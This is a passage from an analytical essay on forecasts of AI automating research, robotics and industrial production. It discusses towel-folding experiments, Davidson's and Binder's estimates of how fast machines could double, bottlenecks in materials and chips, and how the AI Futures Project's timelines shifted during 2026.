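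A general model may also be able to use touch without first training on large amounts of touch data. Dong and colleagues report that Astra, given touch readings as images, beat the strongest specialised systems by 13 to 23 percentage points on nineteen simulated tasks involving close contact. This weakens Brooks's objection about training data, but a real robot still needs sensitive and durable fingers to produce the readings.

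Patel's remark about remote control is another partial reply. If a person can fold a shirt through a robot's cameras and simple grippers, the hardware is good enough for that job, and better control software could do it too. Brooks could answer that the operator knows from a lifetime of touching cloth how it would feel in the grippers, and that a model would have to acquire that knowledge some other way.

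### Folding unfamiliar laundry

Physical Intelligence's robot can already fold clothes it has never seen, in a home it has never visited, but it learned from people's demonstrations and corrections. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, Astra folded a towel with two robot arms after watching a video of the task, without any training for it. When Astra moved one arm at a time, it succeeded in all five attempts, averaging 51 minutes and $24 of computing per towel. When it moved both arms at once, the time fell to 21 minutes, but it succeeded in only three of five attempts.

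A towel is much easier to fold than a basket of mixed clothes. Even if every garment were as easy, the slower method would need eight and a half hours and about $240 to fold ten. The speed may improve quickly. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicted that by next year AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil is otherwise more cautious than many forecasters about how soon AI will automate everything.

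As of late 2026, a project to build a practical laundry robot would divide roughly as follows:

| Step | Does it still need a human engineer? |
|---|---|
| Install and calibrate the arms and cameras | Yes |
| Connect the robot to a computer and read its sensors | Hardly, if the robot is an existing model |
| Set safe limits on movement | Yes, though AI can write much of the code |
| Provide examples of folding | Yes for fast, reliable folding; a single video was enough for slow towel folding |
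| Write a program that judges the result | Partly; AI can write it, but people choose the examples and check that it works |
| Crumple the clothes for the next attempt | No, but it may need human labour |
| Choose and tune the training method | Yes so far for laundry; AI has done it for pins and zip ties |
| Correct mistakes during a fold | Usually not |

Engineers currently repeat several of these steps for every new task. A household robot might need hundreds of skills, so even a few days of engineering for each would add up to years of work. Astra folded towels with the same cameras and control software that it used for throwing and for tasks with dice and blocks, which suggests a way to avoid this repetition. If general models became fast and precise enough, engineers would only need to set up each type of robot once, and the model could learn a new task from a video or a written request.

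## Building machines without human engineers or workers

A robot that learns to fold towels from a video still needs motors, cameras and chips, which people currently design and make. Under premise 5, AI systems would do the design work, and machines would eventually do the building. This process can sustain itself only if the machines can make everything that goes into new machines, including the chips that run the AI.

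### Software, chip design and chip factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, which drives a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories, so the number of chips grows.

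| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each turn | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model, but much less for later improvements to it | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | 65% |
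| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% |

The percentages are very rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. Chip production has the highest percentage because doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, whereas software research has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research comes first because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research is more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, so AI developers have less data to train on. Researchers also have to test new hardware physically. Chip production comes last because it involves many kinds of physical work, from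 mining to operating delicate machines.

Software improvements also face shorter delays than hardware improvements. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but making as many new chips as there are AI chips already in use takes about a year, judging by how fast Nvidia's sales have doubled.

Progress in one loop could also speed up the others. In one scenario, software quickly improves about 1,000-fold, then progress slows and picks up again only once AI is improving and making chips. Significantly superhuman AI would then arrive after a long industrial expansion, so capable robots might be needed before much of the AI progress that is expected to produce them.

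### AI design, human hands

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the growth of physical production into three stages, starting with AI-directed human labour. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and give each one specific advice. AI would also improve how whole factories run and coordinate large projects.

They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions would make workers twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10.

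The threefold gain from better management looks optimistic. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than an average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the productivity gap between plants comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management. New manual workers would also need tools and places to work.

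Even a much smaller gain would change how work is divided between people and AI. In a robot factory, for example, AI might design the robot, choose the suppliers and lay out the production line, while a worker threads a cable through a robot's wrist, following instructions from an earpiece. The factory would have no human engineers, but a strike would still shut it down. Output could rise quickly as AI improved the work, but after that it could grow only as fast as the workforce, because a company can't copy workers the way it copies a model.

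This stage could begin before robots are dexterous, because it requires only better thinking. How fast it spread would depend on regulation and on whether people were willing to work under constant observation. Even AI research still relies on people to oversee the data centres (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, August 2026).

### Factories that can copy themselves

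Human work can become only so efficient, so further growth would require machines to take over the manual work. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen gradually, with people keeping the jobs at which they still have the greatest advantage. By the end of this second stage, a network of factories that supply each other with parts and machines could reproduce all its own equipment, though no single robot would build a copy of itself. Many early robots might be humanoid because people designed today's equipment for human bodies.

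The third and most speculative stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines would build a wide range of structures. Smaller things can grow faster, partly because they have more surface for taking in material relative to their mass. In ideal conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes. These organisms show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could design something that multiplies as fast as fruit flies and can also build a power station.

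Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to take off after AI software does, because physical tasks are more varied and AI companies have less data on them. They also expect it to grow more slowly at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots probably take one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

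The argument about copying is stronger. Robot control software is improving quickly, as the previous section showed. An update could improve every robot already in use, but it couldn't increase the number of robots.

### How quickly machines could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. One method compares the value of factories' equipment with the value they add each year. For US manufacturing in 2022, this gives:

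doubling time ≈ $5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years

If the factories made only more factory equipment, they could replace their own value in about two years. Building a complex factory often takes over a year, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. The overall estimate is therefore about a year or less.

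The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories costs more than using existing ones, especially if they are built quickly, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper AI labour then lowers it to about one year.

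Davidson and Hadshar trust the payback method less. It also values the robot's work at today's wages, which would be hard to justify once hundreds of millions of robots were competing for the same jobs. They estimate a doubling time of roughly a year in their main text and "a few years" in their appendix. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled over six years.

Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. After five years and three months, there would be 512 times as many robots. However, if the cost of one essential kind of equipment fell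 more slowly, that equipment could limit overall growth.

### Binder's yearly doubling

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, August 2026) gives a more detailed estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

The data come from the US government's input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945, he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was correct to within a couple of percentage points.

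Binder combined the tables with a method from the mathematician John von Neumann for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. For an economy with a single product, the calculation would be:

growth rate = (output − materials used up − equipment worn out) / equipment needed

Suppose that making $100 of output a year requires $80 of equipment, uses up $50 of materials and wears out $10 of the equipment. If the remaining $40 goes into new equipment, the economy grows by 40/80, or 50%, a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in about 1.4 years. Binder solved the equivalent equations for all the industries together and also found which mix of industries would grow fastest. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, but robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4%.

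Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labour at $30 an hour. Doubling takes much longer because the robot needs machine tools, steel and electricity to work with, and the equipment that supplies them takes longer to reproduce.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the main costs and delays one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

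| What the estimate includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run around the clock, with maintenance breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

These figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy produces too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition and finds that electricity and other utilities would take the longest to expand. With plausible construction delays and savings rates, their output would take four to five years to double, then roughly half as long to double again. At first, investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction work, and Binder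 thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

Other production methods could be faster. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save on human labour, but cheap robot labour would make some older methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more workers but needed less equipment per ton of steel. By combining such changes, Binder gets doubling times of four to eight months.

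The estimate assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do the work, and no recursive self-improvement to superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on premise 3. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not be.

But Binder assumes that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots well enough to replace manual workers. Current systems are far from this. *Import AI 483* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 21.67% on WorldLeague, a test of 60 simulated robot tasks. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, since the tables contain no evidence about when robots will be good enough.

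### When machines can't make a fifth of their inputs

Suppose a set of machines is worth $100 million and makes $100 million of new equipment each year, which starts work the following year. If the machines can make everything they need, their number doubles every year.

Now suppose the machines can't make a fifth of what goes into each new set, perhaps because it requires hand assembly or advanced chips. If outsiders can supply as much of it as the machines need at the same price, the owners can sell $20 million of output to buy it, so a new set still costs $100 million and the doubling time doesn't change. If the price of that fifth rises fivefold, a new set costs $180 million and the doubling time rises to about 1.6 years.

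A fixed yearly supply is a bigger problem. If each year's supply is enough for only one new set and nothing can replace it, the owners have two sets after one year and three after two. If other inputs can partly replace the missing fifth, growth slows less. For this case, the table uses a standard formula in which output is proportional to the number of machines raised to the power 0.8, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

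| Supply of the missing fifth | First doubling | Fourth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as needed, at the same price | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Fixed, but partly replaceable | 1 year | 1.5 years | 20 years |
| Fixed and irreplaceable | 1 year | 8 years | 1,023 years |

The size of the missing share matters less than whether its supply can grow. An irreplaceable part could limit production in the same way even if it made up only 1% of the cost.

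Binder argues that human labour would limit production less than this suggests. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and AI might learn the last task in the meantime.

The economists Jones and Tonetti expect such tasks, which they call "weak links", to slow growth far more. In their model, automation makes output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher in 2060. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation would spread. Binder starts after AI has taken over nearly all physical work, while Jones and Tonetti model the path there, so both could be right if the last tasks take decades to automate.

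### Metals and energy

Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining would hardly slow overall growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of US output. But some metals, such as copper, would become much harder to mine. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would require mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. In an economy ten times as large, the ore would contain about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today, and mining would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the metal is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be bulkier.

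Oil would run short sooner, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With plants running around the clock, switching entirely to nuclear power, or to solar panels and batteries, would raise the doubling time from under 11 months to about a year and a half. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees isn't enough for a reliable supply, so growth using solar power would probably be slower.

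Solar panels also take time to generate the energy used to make them. If that took a year, an economy powered by solar panels couldn't double in less than about eight months, even if it used all its electricity to make more panels.

### Specialised suppliers and slow construction

Advanced chips are a more worrying bottleneck than metals. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production might be much harder to double than production in other industries, because its supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips account for only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that extra investment could make up for the delays. But Binder hadn't studied the question in detail and accepted that a bottleneck might not be visible within a larger category in the data.

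The commenter's argument is stronger for the first few years. Input-output tables measure purchases in dollars, so they can't show whether more money would produce another chip-printing machine within a year. Over a decade, suppliers could train more staff or robots could take over their work, which would make Binder's reply more convincing.

Construction time limits growth in every industry. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder models the effect with an equation for a single industry:

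g = a × e^(−gτ)

Here g is the growth rate, a is how much new equipment each unit of equipment makes per year, and τ is the delay before new equipment starts work. If machines produce equipment worth as much as themselves each year and installation takes another year, their number doubles in about 1.2 years. If they become ten times as productive but installation still takes a year, the doubling time falls only to about five months. Further gains in productivity therefore help less and less unless installation also gets faster. Robot crews could shorten installation by working at night, but they would still have to wait for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure.

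### Permission to build

Governments could slow the process with permits or stop it by banning automated factories. Some of Binder's estimates assume that AI would eliminate regulatory delays, which seems unlikely while people still have authority over construction. But permits alone probably wouldn't prevent rapid growth. With plants running around the clock, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17 if the materials in new buildings sat unused for an average of two years before the buildings opened.

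Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because the factories could move to a neighbouring state or another country, and any country that allowed them would soon be much richer. The chip industry is an exception for now, because much of its supply chain is in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If those governments agreed to restrict chip exports, a country that allowed automated factories might not get enough chips to run them.

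### Experiments that can't be hurried

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that some areas of natural science are harder to automate than coding or mathematics, because researchers may have to run slow experiments to test a new compound or a prediction about physics. He also said it was an open question whether the self-improvement loop could close "without a human in the loop". Hassabis counts robotics as part of artificial general intelligence and thinks the need for hardware could limit how fast such systems improve themselves.

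Dario Amodei, speaking alongside him, said AI may not be able to speed up some parts of the loop, such as chips, chip manufacturing and training time. He still found it hard to see how AI that can do everything people do could be more than a few years away.

New chip technology depends on materials research, which is difficult for AI systems even apart from the wait for results. Clark describes MatScope, which tests AI systems on materials science. On 200 questions about metal alloys, models' success rates ranged from 13.5% to 19%. In a separate set of 20 investigations, OpenAI's Astra improved its predictions as experimental results came in, but its score rose only from 32% to 37.5%. AI systems that interpret experiments poorly will need to run more experiments, each of which takes laboratory time.

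A factory can copy a proven robot without new science, and Binder's yearly doubling doesn't rely on any. But better chips, cheaper robots and atomic-scale machines all require physical tests, though a growing economy could build more laboratories to run them. If those tests remained slow, the number of machines might still double every year or two, but the doubling time probably wouldn't shrink to weeks.

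## Forecasts of the sequence and the assumptions behind them

Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double its physical output every year has no start date. Forecasters give dates, but most cover only one or two links of the sequence, and they use different milestones. Mowshowitz points out that an AI "timeline" may run until a system has a particular ability, until AI changes the physical world, or until people no longer have a working role in AI research. So two forecasters who name the same year may expect very different things.

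Forecasts for continual learning range from Amodei's, within a year or two of February 2026, to Patel's, even odds by 2032. Kokotajlo still expects automated research to solve the problem. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo said that once AI does all the research, weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly".

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved in 2026

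The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts for three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

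Early in 2026, the group forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

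Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two methods. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extends coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

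time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, gives November 2027. Keeping the five-month doubling time but starting from an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029.

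The forecasters combined the methods with their own judgement to reach these dates for the Automated Coder:

| August 2026 forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They agree to within months on the earliest plausible date, but Kokotajlo and Lifland are 40 years apart on the latest.

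In November the group forecast a more demanding milestone and still gave earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

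METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues more than any other evidence. They read it as implying that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. A result this surprising could also mean that METR's estimate is too high.

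They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| What the method extends | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in researchers' output | Mid-2028 |
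| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on data from Anthropic. If the company's recent models are unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason. The February date also moves later if the model is set to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. However, several of the simpler methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

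### Clark, Christiano and Erdil

Clark wrote in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027. This milestone differs from the Superhuman AI Researcher because a model might train a successor by following known methods while its company still preferred human researchers for finding new ones.

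Clark relied on public evidence, mostly benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. He put less weight on 2027 because he thinks research needs some creativity, which AI hadn't yet shown in a transformative way. If 2028 ends without such a model, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people must fix.

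Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, which is much stronger, within a year if development doesn't slow, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

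Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the debate with Kokotajlo, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely.

Erdil said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about the software loop. He doubts that better AI could keep finding much more efficient ways to use the same compute and roughly the same real-world data, with gains continuing over many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that research will be fully automated in 2027. Someone could accept that date and still agree with Erdil about what happens next, because their dispute is over premise 3.

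### Interviews with 25 researchers

People who publish forecast dates are not typical of AI researchers. To get a wider range of views, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, who would get to use such systems, what risks they would pose, and what rules they would need.

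Seventeen participants described a similar path in which AI gets very good at coding and then takes over research. Researchers at leading companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough to follow this path, while academics more often saw obstacles that only new ideas could remove. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

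Both sides offered reasons for the disagreement. Some company researchers said they had watched one predicted obstacle after another turn out not to matter. Academics described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI, and one PhD student said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics added that AI companies need to impress investors. These reasons account for the division but don't show which group is right.

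Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 14% who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Some participants were recommended by other participants. The study is therefore useful for understanding the reasons behind each view, but it doesn't reliably show how common each view is. It also defines AI research automation broadly, as any AI that contributes meaningfully to developing frontier models, so participants who agree that such systems are coming don't necessarily expect full automation.

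Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on deployment expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use. If so, outsiders might not learn until months later that one of the forecast milestones had been reached.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted a development within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate.

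| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
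| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Not yet large (most forecasters) | Not yet large |

Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for several benchmarks in 2025 were close to the results. For example, forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points.

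*AI 2027* made more detailed predictions, and many of them came true late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But that average relies heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts notes that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the change may be real, but so large a shift within a year also suggests that nobody measures the acceleration well.

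A good record of forecasting benchmark results mainly shows that a forecaster can extend trends on tasks with clear answers. That skill helps predict when coding and well-specified research will be automated, and Todd's results are a good reason to take early dates for both seriously. It helps much less with premise 3, because no company has yet run a fully automated research loop, so there is no trend to extend. *AI 2027*'s account of late 2027 could therefore be wrong even if its earlier predictions had all been correct.

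Robots are even further from what these benchmarks test. The last row of the table is also a reason for caution, because AI progress in mathematics exceeded nearly every forecast, but AI has not yet had a large effect on the wider economy.

### Automating the economy first

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a different order, in which AI spreads widely through the economy before it replaces researchers. They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work throughout the economy, and less from automating research. They thought people overrate how much economic growth comes from deliberate research and development. They also argued that research takes more than abstract reasoning, because scientists have to run experiments, handle equipment and work with other people. An AI that could do all of this, they argued, could do most other jobs too.

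In this order, feedback comes through customers. A firm pays for AI that does its accounts, the developer spends the money on chips, and the work provides experience that no data centre could generate. Robots could also improve through years of paid use, without needing a breakthrough by automated researchers.

So far, research at AI companies seems to have sped up before the economy has. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, while Todd sees no large effects on GDP or employment. This only weakly favours the research-first order. Programming is unusually easy to automate, so AI companies would feel the effects early in either order. AI is also spreading through other work faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%.

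A better test would be a period in which an AI company's compute stopped growing. If its progress kept accelerating, the software loop would be strong enough to work without the rest of the economy. If progress slowed until more chips arrived, Erdil and Barnett's order would look more likely. Leading companies have kept buying chips, so this has not happened yet.

How companies use their best models is another clue to what they expect. Ten of Field and colleagues' participants mentioned that compute used to serve customers is unavailable for research. One argued that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries, in which case a company should keep its model to itself. A startup founder replied, in effect, that companies can't hold a model back because they need to show investors revenue. If the leading companies started turning away paying customers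 to free compute for automated research, that would be strong evidence that they expected research automation to matter most.

The research-first order also depends on how broadly the gains from automated research apply. Its hardest test is whether automated research can soon produce models that handle cloth and tools well without years of data from working robots.

### Dates for robots

People who sell robots, or the chips inside them, give the earliest dates. Elon Musk predicts that Tesla could sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027 for as little as $20,000, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in January that humanoid robots would match human ability in 2026. In the autumn, the best general models still rarely completed a whole task in Leet and colleagues' tests on a real two-armed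 robot. The head of Neura Robotics expects AI and robots to take over every physical task within two to five years, according to *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* in Tom's Guide.

Erdil, who does not sell robots, made a much narrower prediction for 2027, that robots would do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. In *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74% that someone will sell, for under $20,000, a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video. A robot might qualify even if it worked much more slowly than a person.

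Selling the first such robot is also very different from replacing a workforce. Yann Riviere, a professional forecaster, points out in a comment in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots.

The slowest forecast is for when robots will compete with people on cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. In a typical year, robots have mastered only about 2% of the physical work they could not yet do, and at that rate it would take about 34 years to halve what remains.

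These figures apply if human engineers keep improving robots at the old pace. In the predicted sequence, automated researchers speed up that progress, so the 40-year figure isn't evidence against it. The figure does show how much faster prices would have to fall. At ten times the old rate, the same reduction would take four years.

Amodei's robot forecast is one of the few that are conditional on automated research. He expected a revolution in robotics a year or two after a "country of geniuses in a data center". If Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrived at the end of 2027 and counted as such a country, his forecast would put capable robots in 2028 or 2029.

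### The whole chain, with invented numbers

None of these forecasters gives a probability for the full sequence, and multiplying their separate numbers would combine incompatible milestones. Invented probabilities can still show what that probability depends on. Suppose someone judges each of the following claims without knowing whether the others are true. The last claim combines premises 4 and 5.

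| Claim | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems will learn continually as well as people do | 60% |
| AI will fully automate AI research | 70% |
| Automated research would sustain its own acceleration | 50% |
| The resulting AI would produce capable robots without human engineering | 60% |

If the four claims are independent, the chance that all are true is:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

If automated research doesn't require continual learning, the first claim drops out and the result rises to 21%.

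The claims are probably not independent, however. All four may depend partly on whether skills that AI learns on measurable tasks carry over to messier ones. Suppose there is an even chance that they carry over well. In that case the four probabilities are 90%, 95%, 85% and 90%. If the skills carry over badly, the probabilities are 30%, 45%, 15% and 30%. Each claim still has the same average probability as in the table, but the chance that all four are true is now:

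½ × (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90) + ½ × (0.30 × 0.45 × 0.15 × 0.30) ≈ 33%

| | Claims independent | Claims share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning required | 13% | 33% |
| Continual learning not required | 21% | 37% |

With these numbers, the shared cause matters more than whether continual learning is necessary. Dropping the claim about continual learning adds only four points in the right-hand column, because that claim mostly fails when the others fail too. If the four claims were as closely linked as possible, the probability that all of them hold would be 50%, the probability of the least likely one. If they tended to fail under different circumstances, it could be close to zero. Someone who multiplies four separate guesses is therefore making a strong assumption, perhaps without noticing, that the claims are independent.

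### If companies or governments slow down

The forecasts also need more than good trend lines. Each one depends on conditions that could fail while the rest of the reasoning was sound:

| Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR measured the speed-up correctly; AI caused most of it; recent trends continue; no substantial deliberate slowdown |
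| Clark: 60% chance by the end of 2028 that a frontier model can train its successor | Models keep improving with scale; they become creative enough, or the work needs little creativity |
| Christiano: one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Automation rapidly raises the amount and quality of research labour; development doesn't slow |
| Erdil: about 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | A fixed supply of compute and real-world data probably limits the software loop |
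| Metaculus: 74% chance of a cheap robot that learns from video before 2030 | Robots become cheap and learn usefully from video; automated research isn't necessary |
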